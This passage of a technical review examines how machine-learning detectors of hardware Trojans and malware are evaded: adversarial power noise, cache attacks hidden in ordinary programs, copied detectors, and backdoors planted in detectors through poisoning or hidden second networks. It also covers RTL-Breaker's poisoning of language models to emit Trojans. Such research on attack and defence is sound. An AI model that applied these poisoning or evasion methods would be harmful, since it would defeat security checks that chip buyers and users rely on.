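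A rewritten circuit may also be suspiciously large. Wang and colleagues calculate that *AttackGNN* enlarged the circuits in their reverse-engineering test by 54% to 113%. A buyer comparing cores from several vendors would probably notice the extra area, since it affects the cost of every chip. *NetDeTox* usually added less than 40% to the same circuits. Against the piracy detector, about 42% of its rewritten circuits were smaller than the originals, though none of these measurements involved a Trojan.

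Rewriting only the Trojan adds far less circuitry, because the Trojan is a small part of the design. The ten or so extra nets in Hasegawa and colleagues' attack would increase the number of nets by about 3% in a small serial port and 0.2% in an s38417 circuit. Few buyers would notice either increase, especially without a clean version for comparison.

Whether a disguise works also depends on the form in which the vendor delivers the core. If the buyer receives RTL and synthesises it, the buyer's tools choose the gates, and a disguise that depends on a particular arrangement of gates may not survive. A buyer who receives a netlist could resynthesise it before running the detector, provided the detector's training circuits had gone through the same process. The attack papers don't test this defence, and it would do little against *TrojanGYM*, which changes the RTL itself.

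## Can detectors that read power traces or processor counters be evaded?

Researchers have evaded both kinds of detector, but only indirectly. Power traces and counter values are measurements, so an attacker has to change the chip or program and rely on that change to shift the readings the right way. A vendor who rewrites a netlist, by contrast, directly edits the data the detector reads.

### How a power trace gives a Trojan away

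A power trace is a series of measurements of the power a chip draws during an operation, such as encrypting a block of data. Engineers record traces with and without an active Trojan, label them and train a classifier to tell them apart. They use electromagnetic traces in much the same way, but record them with a probe near the chip that picks up some regions more strongly than others.

*HTnet* (Faezi, Yasaei and Al Faruque, 2021) avoids the need for a golden chip through transfer learning, which applies what a network learned on one task to another. But its detector looks for a triggered Trojan, so the inspector may record nothing useful if the trigger stays off during the measurement.

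Noise and manufacturing variation both limit a detector that reads power traces, but averaging repeated traces reduces only the noise. Suppose a chip draws 50 milliwatts (mW), an active Trojan adds 0.5 mW, and random noise shifts each reading by about 2 mW. The Trojan's effect is too small to see in one trace, but averaging 400 traces cuts the noise to about 0.1 mW and makes the effect visible. If another clean chip of the same design always draws 51 mW, its average will also be 51 mW, and the two clean chips will differ by 1 mW, twice the Trojan's effect.

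Liu and colleagues note that ageing alters the electrical behaviour of chips salvaged from old equipment, so a detector trained on new chips may misjudge them. *LASCA*, a paper on finding Trojans from signal delays, warns that a golden chip from one foundry can't serve as the reference for chips from another. Relying more on the shape of a trace than on its overall level helps a classifier, but examples from one circuit board may still be unreliable for judging a different chip.

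### Noise built into the circuit

Omidi, Khasawneh and Alouani (2024), in *Evasive Hardware Trojan through Adversarial Power Trace*, hid Trojans from the classifier HTnet by adding a small circuit that only draws power. Their attacker can alter the chip's design and knows that a model will inspect its power trace, but can't change that model. The attacker trains a stand-in model and uses it to calculate a pattern of extra power that makes the classifier label Trojan traces as Trojan-free.

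Real hardware restricts this pattern in ways that a purely simulated attack could ignore. The extra circuit can only add to the chip's power, and it has no access to a trace before the inspector records it, so one pattern has to work on all traces. The disguised chip therefore draws even more power than before rather than returning to normal, but the pattern moves its trace into a region that the classifier has learned to label as clean.

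The experiment covered six Trojans from Trust-Hub, all in an AES encryption core. HTnet detected 92% to 100% of the Trojan traces before the attack, which added noise peaking at 0.5 to 2 mW. With the noise, it detected none in simulations of a custom chip and at most 0.7% on a Spartan-6 FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can reconfigure.

Omidi and colleagues report that a single transistor is enough, but that figure comes from the simulated chip and leaves out the memory that stores the pattern and the signal that starts it at the right moment. The FPGA version needed up to four small oscillators or two arithmetic blocks. When they dropped the assumption that the noise starts in step with the encryption, it needed up to 14 oscillators or seven arithmetic blocks, and up to 7 mW. Recording from an unpredictable starting point would therefore make the attack require more hardware but would not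 stop it.

In two of the six cases, adding the noise to clean traces made HTnet label all of them infected. In those cases the attacker would need to limit the noise to times when the Trojan is active, because constant noise would raise an alarm even while the Trojan is dormant.

As a defence, Omidi and colleagues filtered the traces to keep only the frequencies at which the circuit's power normally varies. The results differed sharply between Trojans:

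| Trojan | Caught without noise | Caught with noise | Caught with noise and filter | Peak noise needed without filter | Peak noise needed with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-T400 | 97% | 0% | No useful filter found | 0.6 mW | – |
| AES-T500 | 92% | 0% | 48% | 1.2 mW | 35 mW |
| AES-T600 | 94% | 0% | 33% | 1 mW | 35 mW |
| AES-T700 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.2 mW | 11 mW |
| AES-T800 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 2 mW | 12 mW |
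| AES-T1800 | 94% | 0% | No useful filter found | 0.5 mW | – |

The filter fully restored detection for two Trojans. For AES-T500 and AES-T600, it cancelled the effect of the noise but also removed useful information, so the detector missed more than half of the traces even when no noise disguised the Trojan. An attacker who knows about the filter can confine the noise to the frequencies it lets through. Getting past the filter took 6 to 35 times as much power, which an inspector might notice with an ordinary power measurement. Training the detector on noisy traces helped against weak noise but was less reliable against strong noise and lowered accuracy on ordinary traces.

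Omidi and colleagues attacked only one classifier, so their results don't show how well other power detectors would do. They don report whether noise designed for one model also fools a different one. They didn't test a detector trained only on clean chips, such as the screening method of Thummala and colleagues, to which the extra power might make a chip look more abnormal. They also didn't use an electromagnetic probe, which might reveal where on the chip the noise comes from.

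### Could altered feature values exist in a real chip?

Some attacks on side-channel Trojan detectors edit the feature values in a dataset without changing any hardware. Researchers have fooled such classifiers more than half the time this way. This shows a weakness in the classifiers, but an attacker can exploit it only if some working chip would produce the edited values.

Many combinations of power-trace values are physically impossible. For example, an attacker can't set average power above peak power, because both come from the same trace. A circuit that only adds consumption also can't produce a value that requires less power, although an attacker who controls the layout might save power elsewhere. Even when the values are possible, the chip has to produce nearly the same ones across temperatures and manufacturing variations.

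Omidi and colleagues show that at least some calculated changes remain effective when produced in hardware. Their FPGA could adjust its power only in steps of about 1 mW, so it reproduced the intended noise pattern far less accurately than the simulated chip did, but the noise still worked. An attack that edits features would also have to be shown to work in hardware before its success rate could count as an evasion rate for chips.

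### What processor counters pick up

Counter-based detectors look for the events that cache attacks tend to cause. In Flush+Reload, a program removes a piece of shared data from the cache, waits, and then times a new read of it. A fast read means another program used the data in the meantime. Repeating this can reveal a secret key, and normally causes many cache misses, which are reads that go to the slower main memory.

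A detector reads the counters at regular intervals and either compares the counts with a fixed threshold or passes them to a trained classifier. Some detectors look for counts that match known attacks, which works well until the attack changes. Others learn what harmless programs look like and flag departures, so they can catch new attacks but raise false alarms when a harmless program behaves unusually.

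Early results for detectors that read processor counters were encouraging. Demme, Maycock and colleagues (2013), in *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection*, found that a detector trained on counter data from a few variants of a malware family could identify many others. *Unsupervised Anomaly-based Malware Detection using Hardware Features* (2014) argued that attackers would find these low-level features harder to control directly than information from the operating system.

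Detectors were designed on the assumption that every cache attack causes more cache hits and misses than ordinary software. *Flush+Flush* (Gruss, Maurice and colleagues, 2015) soon provided a counterexample, an attack that infers what is in the cache from how long the processor takes to remove data from it. The attacking program never reads the data, so it doesn't cause the cache misses that detectors look for.

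### Can the counts separate harmful programs from harmless ones?

Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware*, argue that detectors that read processor counters have a problem even when nobody tries to evade them. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, but an ordinary user may also encrypt files for privacy. The processor does similar work in both cases, and its counters don't record who holds the key, which is the difference between the two.

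They also found that earlier experiments had made the task too easy. Several had tested a detector on new recordings of the same programs it was trained on, much as the pooled tests of Trojan detectors had mixed gates from the same circuits into both training and test data. Others had used data collected in virtual machines, simulated computers running inside a real one. When Zhou and colleagues ran two benchmark programs both in a virtual machine and directly on a real computer, no event had identical counts in the two settings, and the counts for most events were only weakly correlated.

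In their own test, Zhou and colleagues ran 962 harmless and 962 malicious programs on real machines and kept the test programs out of the training data. Over 1,000 repetitions, the best model, a random forest, had an F1 of about 0.81. More than 20% of the detectors' alarms were false. The researchers calculate that such a detector would flag 264 programs in a standard Windows 7 installation.

They conclude that counters can't distinguish malware from harmless software, which is a stronger claim than their results support. On data that is half malware, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67, so a score of 0.81 shows that the counts carry some information. The problem, as with Trojan gates, is that real targets are rare. If a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 20% of harmless programs, one in five of its alarms is false on the balanced data, but on a computer with 999 harmless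 programs and one malicious one, it would raise about 200 false alarms.

Zhou and colleagues also put ransomware inside the text editor Notepad++. None of their classifiers detected the combination, even after training on the ransomware and the editor separately. *A Cautionary Tale*, a 2021 follow-up by Zhou, Gupta and colleagues, reports that many researchers had since avoided the experimental shortcomings criticised in the earlier work. Better experiments make the scores more accurate, but they can't add information that the counters didn't record.

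The counts themselves are another source of error, because the same program can give different counts on each run. Das and colleagues found that, partly for this reason, more than 45% of the papers they examined in fields such as performance analysis advised against relying on counters. Of 41 security papers, all recommended counters but only four acknowledged this variation. Yet a variation of 1–5% can be enough to make some security models perform poorly.

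One response is to use only events whose counts should not vary between runs. *HPCCFA* (2026) describes a way to check that a program has followed its expected path, using events such as completed instructions and branches taken. It excludes cache hits and misses because their counts can change from run to run. A detector of cache attacks can't easily exclude them, because cache activity is the main thing it needs to measure. Even completed instructions are not always a safe choice, because of the overcounting and page-fault tricks that Das and colleagues describe.

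### Hiding a cache attack in ordinary work

Kosasih (2023), in *A Tale of Unrealized Hope*, surveyed 48 papers on detecting cache attacks with processor counters. Only eight included tests on modified attacks. The published results were also difficult to check. Kosasih requested any code that was not already online, but only two of the detectors worked.

Kosasih therefore built another detector, a neural network that reads five kinds of cache event for every running program ten times a second. In a test, it caught all 1,000 attacks and raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless samples. Kosasih then hid two attacks, Flush+Reload and Spectre, inside a version of the GCC compiler used as a benchmark, so that the attack code ran only occasionally between long stretches of normal work. Spectre tricks a processor into running instructions it should not and reads the leaked data through the cache.

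| Detector | Plain Spectre caught | Plain Flush+Reload caught | Hidden attacks caught | Compiler flagged with no attack inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published threshold detector | 73% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Published neural network | 100% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Kosasih's neural network | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The published neural network detected 100% of hidden attacks, but this is not evidence that it can recognize them, because it also flagged the compiler when no attack was hidden inside. The other two detectors missed every hidden attack because the attack caused too few cache events to stand out from the compiler's.

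After retraining on the hidden attacks, Kosasih's network caught all of them but also flagged every harmless sample. Most of the training data from each infected run was ordinary compiler activity labelled "malicious", so the network learned to treat that activity as a sign of attack. Labelling only the short bursts of attack code might work better, but the detector would have to measure over shorter intervals to pick them out. When Kosasih shortened the interval from 100 to 10 milliseconds, the detector missed 43% of even the attacks that weren't hidden.

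Evading detection slows the attack, but not enough to protect the key. Collecting the data needed to recover an encryption key took about 18 hours at the most cautious setting and under six minutes at the least cautious. The detector missed the attack even at the fastest setting, so an attacker facing this detector has no reason to choose a slower one. Kosasih correctly recovered 436 of the key's 459 bits.

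The detector also slows other programs on the computer. A benchmark program's speed fell by 52% when it shared a processor core with the detector, and by 17% when the benchmark ran on all cores. Many of the surveyed papers measured the slowdown in a way that let the detector run on an otherwise idle core, which makes the slowdown look negligible.

In the later paper, Kosasih and colleagues conclude that monitoring counters can't detect attacks hidden in this way. Their experiments support this only for the events and programs they tested, since a processor offers hundreds of events and a different combination might reveal more. Later in 2024, other researchers presented detectors aimed at evasive and interleaved attacks. To answer the criticism from Kosasih and colleagues, such a detector has to catch the hidden attack without flagging the host program when it contains no attack.

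### Copying a malware detector to evade it

Malware authors may also be able to study a detector before they attack. In *RHMD*, Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues (2017) assume that the attacker owns a machine with a similar detector and can see which programs it flags. The attacker runs many programs on the machine and trains a copy of the detector on the results. The researchers used 3,000 malware samples and 554 ordinary Windows programs, and their neural-network copy disagreed with a simple logistic-regression detector in less than 1% of cases.

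They used the copy to choose harmless extra instructions that would make malware look more like normal software. Randomly chosen instructions didn't help, but those chosen with the copy hid most of the malware from the logistic-regression detector and made the programs only about 10% larger and slower. Against a neural-network detector, a slightly heavier change succeeded 80% of the time.

Retraining the logistic-regression detector on the altered malware made it worse at catching the original malware. Retraining worked better for the neural network, which learned to catch the altered programs, but the researchers could copy and evade the retrained version too. After seven rounds of evasion and retraining, the network could no longer separate malware from normal programs. Each round also made the malware slower, so some attackers might have given up earlier.

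### Why random switching helps

Khasawneh and colleagues proposed a defence, RHMD, that keeps several detectors and picks one at random for each stretch of a program's execution. The detectors look at different features, such as the mix of instructions or the pattern of memory addresses, and some use longer stretches than others. An attacker who queries the system can't tell which detector gave each answer.

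The protection comes from the cases on which the detectors disagree. If the system chooses between two detectors equally often, its answer in those cases is a coin toss, and no copy can predict a coin toss correctly more than half the time. The copy therefore has a minimum error that extra queries can't remove:

minimum error of the copy = ½ × share of cases on which the two detectors disagree

If the two detectors disagree on 30% of cases, even the best possible copy will be wrong at least 15% of the time. In an example from Khasawneh and colleagues, one detector is wrong on 20% of cases and the other on 10%, and they put the copy's minimum error between 15% and 40%. The 15% figure assumes that the two detectors never make the same mistake. If the weaker detector also makes all of the better one's mistakes, they disagree on only 10% of cases, and the copy's error could be as low as 5%. This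 defence depends more on the detectors making different mistakes than on how many detectors there are.

With a pool of six detectors, the copy's error was about 25%, and malware altered using such a copy no longer reliably escaped detection. The malware also has to escape detection for as long as it runs. If it can fool four of the six detectors, the chance that ten independent random choices all fall on those four is about 1.7%. But raising an alarm after a single flag would produce many false alarms, so Khasawneh and colleagues average the decisions over several periods, which means malware can occasionally be flagged without raising an alarm.

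Even without evasion, random switching is only as accurate as the average of its detectors, which is less accurate than the best one. Replacing the weaker detectors with more accurate ones would raise that average, but accurate detectors tend to agree with each other, which makes the combined detector easier to copy.

Switching randomly among detectors also has limits. Khasawneh and colleagues confirmed that an attacker who knows every detector in the pool can evade them all, although changing the malware to do so slows it considerably. They suggest regularly drawing a new pool from a larger collection but leave that for future work. They also exclude attackers willing to work very slowly, because some malware, including side-channel attacks, is time-sensitive. Kosasih's hidden Flush+Reload attack weakens that reasoning, since it collected enough data for a key in minutes while spending most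 of its time on harmless work. If no detector in the pool can recognize such an attack, choosing among them at random won't help.

The evidence for RHMD also comes from software that recorded programs inside a virtual machine, a method that Zhou and colleagues criticise. Existing counters do not provide some of the features RHMD used. Khasawneh and colleagues added three detectors to an open-source processor design, which increased its area by 1.72% and its power by 0.78%. These increases are small, but a computer's owner can't add the circuitry to a processor they already have.

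In later work, Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh add random noise to the detector's calculations instead of switching randomly between separate models. Another approach treats the choice of detector as a game in which the defender sets the probability of using each detector and the attacker responds. According to *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2026), RHMD with optimised probabilities detected more than 45% of the malware that the original RHMD had missed, and more than 30% of the evasive malware it had missed. By those figures, up to 70% of the evasive malware that escaped the original RHMD would still escape.

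### What the attacker controls in each case

The three kinds of attacker differ in how closely they can control what a detector reads and in how late they can change it.

| | Supplier of a design file | Attacker who alters a chip | Author of a malicious program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes directly | Gates or source code | Circuits that draw power | Instructions and their timing |
| Detector reads | The file itself | Power or electromagnetic readings | Event counts from a shared processor |
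| Hard to predict | Any resynthesis by the buyer | Measuring equipment, temperature and chip variation | Other programs and the choice of counters |
| Must preserve | The circuit's function and the Trojan | The circuit's function and the Trojan | The attack, at a useful speed |
| Last chance to change the disguise | Delivery | Fabrication, unless the pattern is in rewritable memory | Any time |

The supplier of a design file has the most precise control over the detector's score. A fixed detector gives the same file the same score every time, so a supplier with a copy of the detector can know the result before delivery. Someone who alters a custom chip has to design the disguising noise before the chip exists, using simulations or measurements from similar hardware. An inspector can change the probe, the operating conditions or the classifier after fabrication, when most of the disguise is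 fixed. Omidi and colleagues tested an FPGA, whose owner can measure the result, revise the circuit and try again, so their test doesn't include this difficulty.

A malware author has less precise control over the readings but can revise the program at any time and test it on the same model of processor. Hiding the detector's settings helps only against an attacker who needs to learn them. Kosasih's attack didn't need a copy of the detector because it made the malicious part a very small share of an ordinary program's work.

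## Can the training data and the trained model be trusted?

Researchers have planted backdoors in several Trojan detectors, which then missed up to 100% of the Trojans the backdoors were meant to hide. But the tests on graph detectors were very small, and some of the backdoored models were so inaccurate that a careful buyer would have rejected them.

### Acting before the detector is in use

An attacker who targets a finished detector may have to search for a new way to evade it with each new Trojan. A backdoor planted before the detector is in use avoids this search, because anyone who knows the pattern that the model has learned to classify as clean can add it to an infected circuit without querying the detector.

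Researchers call this pattern a trigger, but hardware Trojans also have triggers, so "marker" is clearer. Unlike a Trojan's trigger, a marker affects only the model's answer, not the circuit's behaviour.

The attacker can be an outside company that trains the model, a contributor to a shared dataset, or the publisher of a model that others download. The training company has the most control and can alter the examples, the labels and the model itself, while a contributor can supply only examples.

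The attack also needs someone to sell the buyer an infected circuit containing the marker. *PoisonedGNN* (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the trainer has an accomplice at an IP vendor. A vendor acting alone could try to poison the training data by contributing to a public dataset, and then sell the infected circuit itself.

Buyers normally test a model on labelled circuits it has not seen. These circuits are unlikely to contain the marker that triggers the backdoor, so the test will probably miss it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out more generally, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, that random spot checks miss wrong answers on inputs that are rare in the test data.

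### A second network inside the detector

Pan and Mishra (2022) describe their attack in *Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans* as the first backdoor in a learned Trojan detector. In their scenario, a company outsources training or uses a pretrained model to save money. They trained a conventional neural network on 50 Trust-Hub netlists, with each suspicious region of a circuit represented by eight numbers, and it reached 98.5% accuracy.

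They then added a second network that takes as input three numbers the detector does not use. This network learns to recognise circuits that the attacker has marked with small changes that preserve their function. It reverses the detector's answer when it recognises a marked circuit and otherwise has no effect. Marking a Trojan that the detector would have missed anyway could therefore expose it.

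Pan and Mishra tried three designs for the second network, and all three reached 100% attack success. The smallest took about 30 seconds to train and needed about five changes to a circuit, but its success rate then fluctuated by around 10 percentage points. The largest needed about 20 changes and was stable. In the same comparison, the evasion attack of Nozawa and colleagues used 44 changes but succeeded less often. The STRIP defence, which mixes a suspect input with clean ones and checks whether the output stays unusually steady, failed to distinguish marked circuits from ordinary ones.

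It is harder to say what a buyer would have noticed, because Pan and Mishra's score for the backdoored model combines right answers on ordinary circuits with wrong answers on marked ones. If half the circuits were marked and all of those fooled the detector, a combined score of 97% would mean 94% accuracy on the ordinary half. The combined scores were only slightly below 98.5%, so the loss of accuracy on ordinary circuits was probably small. But Pan and Mishra don't describe keeping host families separate between training and testing, so the 98.5% itself may be too optimistic for an unfamiliar design.

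### Poisoning a graph detector

*PoisonedGNN* attacks GNN4TJ, the detector that gives one verdict for a whole RTL design. The attacker adds a marker to some infected training circuits and relabels them "clean", then adds the same marker to some clean circuits without changing their labels. The model learns to associate the marker with the label "clean".

Alrahis and colleagues ran three experiments with 29 circuits each. In each experiment, they held out every version of one host for testing: an AES core (five circuits), a PIC microcontroller (five) or an RS232 serial port (eight). Before the attack, GNN4TJ's accuracy was 80%, 80% and 87.5%, respectively.

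They poisoned between 15% and 25% of the training circuits. At 15%, that meant only four circuits, and the attack still succeeded 90% of the time on average. They also varied the size of the marker, measured as a share of the nodes in the circuit's graph. These are the averages over the three hosts:

| Marker size | Marked circuits called clean | Accuracy on unmarked circuits |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – | 82.5% |
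| 20% | 83.06% | 56.67% |
| 30% | 100% | 64.72% |
| 40% | 100% | 69.17% |
| 50% | 100% | 78.06% |

The paper states the success rates for the two smallest markers, and the two rates below them follow from its other averages. The last column covers the test circuits as a buyer would see them, without markers, and includes circuits with and without Trojans.

### Would a buyer accept the backdoored model?

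In the *PoisonedGNN* scenario, the buyer accepts a model only if it reaches a target accuracy, which might come from a contract or from a simpler model the buyer trained. A buyer who expected 80% would reject a model that scored 56.67%. With the largest marker, average accuracy was about four points below normal, and many buyers would accept that.

The largest marker increases the circuit's node count by half, which for the AES core means adding about 7,000 nodes to the original 14,007. Alrahis and colleagues point out that the buyer has no original circuit to compare the size with. Even so, an engineer who read the source code might ask why so much of it has no effect.

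The small test sets make all these percentages unreliable. Each circuit accounts for 20 percentage points in the AES and PIC tests and 12.5 in the RS232 test. A marker that worked only 55% of the time would still succeed on five out of five independent circuits about one time in 20, and these circuits are not independent, because they share a host.

The test sets were also badly unbalanced. When Alrahis and colleagues tried a voting defence, the models classified every circuit as clean and scored 20%, 20% and 12.5%, so each set must have contained just one clean circuit. A detector that flagged every circuit would score 80%, 80% and 87.5%, exactly what GNN4TJ scored before the attack. GNN4TJ may have been flagging every circuit in this experiment, as the released model did when Gohil and colleagues retested it.

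If so, the experiment shows that a marker can change the model's output to "clean", but not that a backdoor can hide in a detector that works well. The averages also imply that models backdoored with the smallest marker missed roughly a third to a half of the infected circuits that had no marker. Part of the 83.06% success rate therefore comes from the models having become worse at finding Trojans in general.

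Alrahis and Sinanoglu (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis*, reduced this damage with an attack called BadGNN. They did not change GNN4TJ's training and, like Pan and Mishra, trained a second network to recognise the marker. The combined model flags a circuit only if GNN4TJ flags it and the second network detects no marker.

| Test host | Accuracy before | Unmarked accuracy, 20% marker | Attack success, 20% marker | Unmarked accuracy, 50% marker | Attack success, 50% marker |
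|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 80% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| PIC | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| RS232 | 87.5% | 75% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 100% |

Both drops in accuracy amount to a single extra mistake. With the larger marker, accuracy did not drop, so the backdoored model would meet any accuracy target that the clean model met on these circuits. A buyer could still notice the extra network if they had specified the number of layers and received the model's weights, but not if they could only send circuits to the trainer's online service.

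A newer attack on the same detector needs less poisoned data. In *GRAFT*, Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao (2026) choose the marker's shape and position by analysing the training circuits and a stand-in model. They report 98% to 100% success after poisoning 5% of the training circuits, which is about one circuit in collections this small. Their test sets again held five, five and eight circuits. They also report a "backdoor accuracy" of about 30%, but they measured it on marked circuits, so it can't be compared with the figures for *PoisonedGNN* or used to predict the result of a buyer's ordinary test.

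### Removing the backdoor or the marker

Retraining a backdoored model on clean circuits does not always remove the backdoor. Alrahis and colleagues tried it on three models backdoored with the largest marker. Retraining for 200 passes through the data, as many as the original training took, cut the attack's success rate from 100% to zero for the AES and PIC models but left it at 100% for the RS232 model. Retraining for 50 passes removed none of the three backdoors.

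The RS232 result is odd, because 200 passes should have been enough to remove the marker's effect on the model. Adding such a large marker to a small circuit may make it look clean to any version of the detector, in which case the marker works partly as an evasion attack. Running the marked circuits through an unpoisoned model would settle the question.

A buyer with the resources and clean data to retrain a model fully hardly needs the outside trainer. Short retraining takes less computation but can't be relied on to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors survive further training by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights.

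Logic optimisation can remove the marker without changing the model. Synthesis software removes logic that it can show to be redundant, and the *PoisonedGNN* marker is redundant by design. When Alrahis and colleagues synthesised marked and unmarked designs for a 22 nm process, the resulting netlists were identical. They present this as an advantage for the attacker, since the marker leaves no trace in the finished chip while the Trojan remains. But the buyer can also use optimisation as a defence, by running the detector on the netlist after the marker has been removed. Optimising the training circuits as well would remove the marker before the model could learn it.

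This defence requires a detector that works on netlists, but GNN4TJ did better on RTL. Alrahis and colleagues also expect that an attacker could build markers that survive optimisation. Nobody has reported whether the markers in *GRAFT* or in Pan and Mishra's attack would survive optimisation.

The buyer also has to trust the synthesis software. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias, 2026) identifies 717 possible attacks through compromised chip-design software or its dependencies, and rates 60 of them as highly feasible. A compromised tool could add a Trojan while removing the marker, so the buyer should run the detector on the tool's output and compare that output with the RTL.

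### Would a detector that labels gates resist?

A detector that labels individual gates may be harder to backdoor through its training data. If it uses only a few rounds of neighbour averaging, a marker near the circuit's outputs can't affect the score of a Trojan gate 20 connections away. A detector such as GNN4TJ combines information from the whole design into one classification, so a marker almost anywhere in the design can influence the result.

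Alrahis and colleagues expect gate-level detectors to resist *PoisonedGNN* for this reason, but they did not test any. An attacker might place markers beside the Trojan, but the markers would have to reach nearly all of the Trojan's gates, because a single gate that is still flagged can reveal it.

The protection also disappears if the attacker controls the model. A hidden second network can examine the whole circuit and suppress every flag when it finds the marker. Alrahis and Sinanoglu say BadGNN would work this way on gate-level detectors, but they tested it only on whole designs. Pan and Mishra backdoored their detector even though it classified separate regions of a circuit, so checking a circuit piece by piece is not enough on its own.

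### Searching the model for a backdoor

A buyer could instead check the model for signs of a backdoor. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme on this problem for several years, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main methods that came out of it. The first is to search a model's weights for statistical oddities, which is quick and works best on small models when the inspector has reference models for comparison. The second is to work backwards from the model to find an input change that switches its answer. This was arguably more successful, but it needs much more computing.

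Graph detectors are small, which favours the first method, although it requires reference models known to be clean. The second is awkward for circuits because it can search only among changes that leave the design working. Reese and colleagues also found that methods developed for one kind of data often failed on another, so success with images is weak evidence that a method will work on netlists.

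They also found "natural" backdoors, where a model learns a misleading shortcut that nobody planted, such as linking cows with grass. Trojan detectors have had many chances to learn such shortcuts. If a detector learned to treat GPT-4's editing style as a sign of infection, an attacker could evade it by avoiding that style, without poisoning anything.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that no search method can catch every backdoor. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can alter any classifier so that an inspector who can only query it, and who lacks a secret key, cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original versions disagree. For certain simple types of network, the backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data.

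These proofs don't transfer directly to Trojan detectors because the proofs assume that attackers can make small, precise changes to a model's numerical inputs, and they can't set a circuit's features at will. The argument is still a good reason not to treat a failed search as proof that a model is clean.

*Black-Box Robustness Probing of Graph Neural Networks for VLSI Circuit Netlists* (Karn, Knechtel and Sinanoglu, 2026) uses only queries to measure how much small changes to a model's input change its output. One of the paper's detectors classified essentially every test gate correctly but was about four times as sensitive at Trojan gates as at clean ones. Such tests of general robustness could help a buyer choose between suppliers, but small changes around ordinary circuits are unlikely to reproduce a secret marker.

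### Knowing where the data and the model came from

Since inspection can't rule out a backdoor, a buyer has reason to control how the model is made. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest requiring an outside trainer to prove that it ran the agreed training procedure correctly. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because some of the backdoors they construct alter only those numbers. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The method suits a buyer who needs only computing power, not one who relies on the trainer's expertise.

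For small detectors, a simpler way to avoid a dishonest trainer is to train them in-house. GNN4TJ's RTL model trains in minutes, so few chip companies would need a cloud service to train it. In-house training doesn't remove the risk from shared data.

Detection scores are little help in judging whether a detector is built on a trustworthy third-party model. For TrojanLoC, Xiao and colleagues tried three language models already trained on hardware code, and all three did almost equally well at flagging infected designs. A buyer comparing their scores would have no reason to prefer the model with the most trustworthy history.

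Recent work on poisoned hardware data is mostly about language models that write circuits rather than about detectors. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) describes RTL-Breaker, an attack that poisons training data so that chosen words in a request make the model produce a Trojan or a slower circuit. It also warns that code from public repositories can be poisoned this way.

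Several defences followed. *SafeTune* (2026) filters suspicious pairs of requests and circuits before training. *RTLGuard* (2026) is meant to repair a poisoned model with the help of a smaller trusted one. Its test models were trained on 10,000 examples, 8,000 of which contained Trojans. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) works while the model is generating output and covers poisoning rates of 1% to 10%, which are closer to what an attacker could slip into a public collection.

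These defences matter indirectly for detectors, because developers now train detectors on circuits that language models generated. The defences don't protect a detector's own labels, but for benchmark circuits the developer can check many of those labels because the original host is available as a golden model. An infected circuit relabelled "clean" should fail an equivalence check against its host, even though the marker alone would pass.

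Label checks don't catch every kind of poisoning. *Bias Busters* (2020) deals with an attack on models that predict which parts of a chip layout will print badly. The poisoned examples had correct labels, so checking the labels would not have revealed the attack. *Bias Busters* also notes that some general defences need a validation set guaranteed to be free of backdoors, which a company that relies on shared data may not have.

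Records of origin can narrow down who might have interfered. A digital signature shows that a model file is the one its publisher released. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) points out that a signature doesn't reveal which data shaped the model, and proposes publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the training data, before training starts, in a log that nobody can edit afterwards. An outsider could then confirm that the developer had not swapped the dataset later. The log can't show that the dataset was clean when it was recorded, so somebody still has to examine the circuits. One specialist can do most of that work for a collection as small as Trust-Hub, as Krieg's audit showed, but most of the checking would have to be automatic for the thousands of infected designs that GPT-4 wrote to retrain GNN4TJ.

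## Does training on adversarial circuits make a detector robust?

Adversarial training helps a detector catch the kinds of disguise its developers trained it on, but it usually causes more false alarms. It is much less certain whether this training also stops an attacker who studies the hardened detector, because few researchers have attacked one directly.

In adversarial training, developers make evasive examples themselves, label them "Trojan" and add them to the training data. Sarihi and colleagues use "adversarial training" to mean training their attacker. They never retrained the sets of test inputs that the attacker learned to avoid, so their results don't show whether adversarial training makes a detector more robust.

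### How R-HTDetector learns from disguised Trojans

Hasegawa and colleagues built R-HTDetector to resist the gate replacements that had fooled their ordinary neural network. Both versions score each net using 51 numbers that describe its structure. Replacing a gate changes these numbers for many nearby nets, so the training software has to edit a circuit and then recalculate them.

The attacks that R-HTDetector should resist try to minimise a more general version of the earlier concealment degree:

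concealment degree = −average of |log(p)|^α over all the Trojan's nets

With α = 1, the formula gives the earlier measure, the average of log(p). With α = 2, nets that are already well hidden get more weight. A third version, labelled α = ∞, uses log(p) for the most suspicious net alone. It isn't the limit of the formula, because a very large α would give nearly all the weight to the best-hidden net.

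The choice affects which disguise an attacker prefers, as the two invented Trojans from the earlier example show:

| Version | Nets at 0.9 and 0.001 | Both nets at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | −3.5 | −1.2 |
| α = 2 | −23.9 | −1.4 |
| α = ∞ | −0.1 | −1.2 |

The first two versions prefer the first Trojan, and the third prefers the second.

For training, Hasegawa and colleagues use log(p) for one net at a time. An attacker hiding a whole Trojan has to compromise between its nets, so they reason that a detector trained on the best disguise for each net should also catch the compromises. The training works as follows:

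1. The software trains the network once on the unaltered data.
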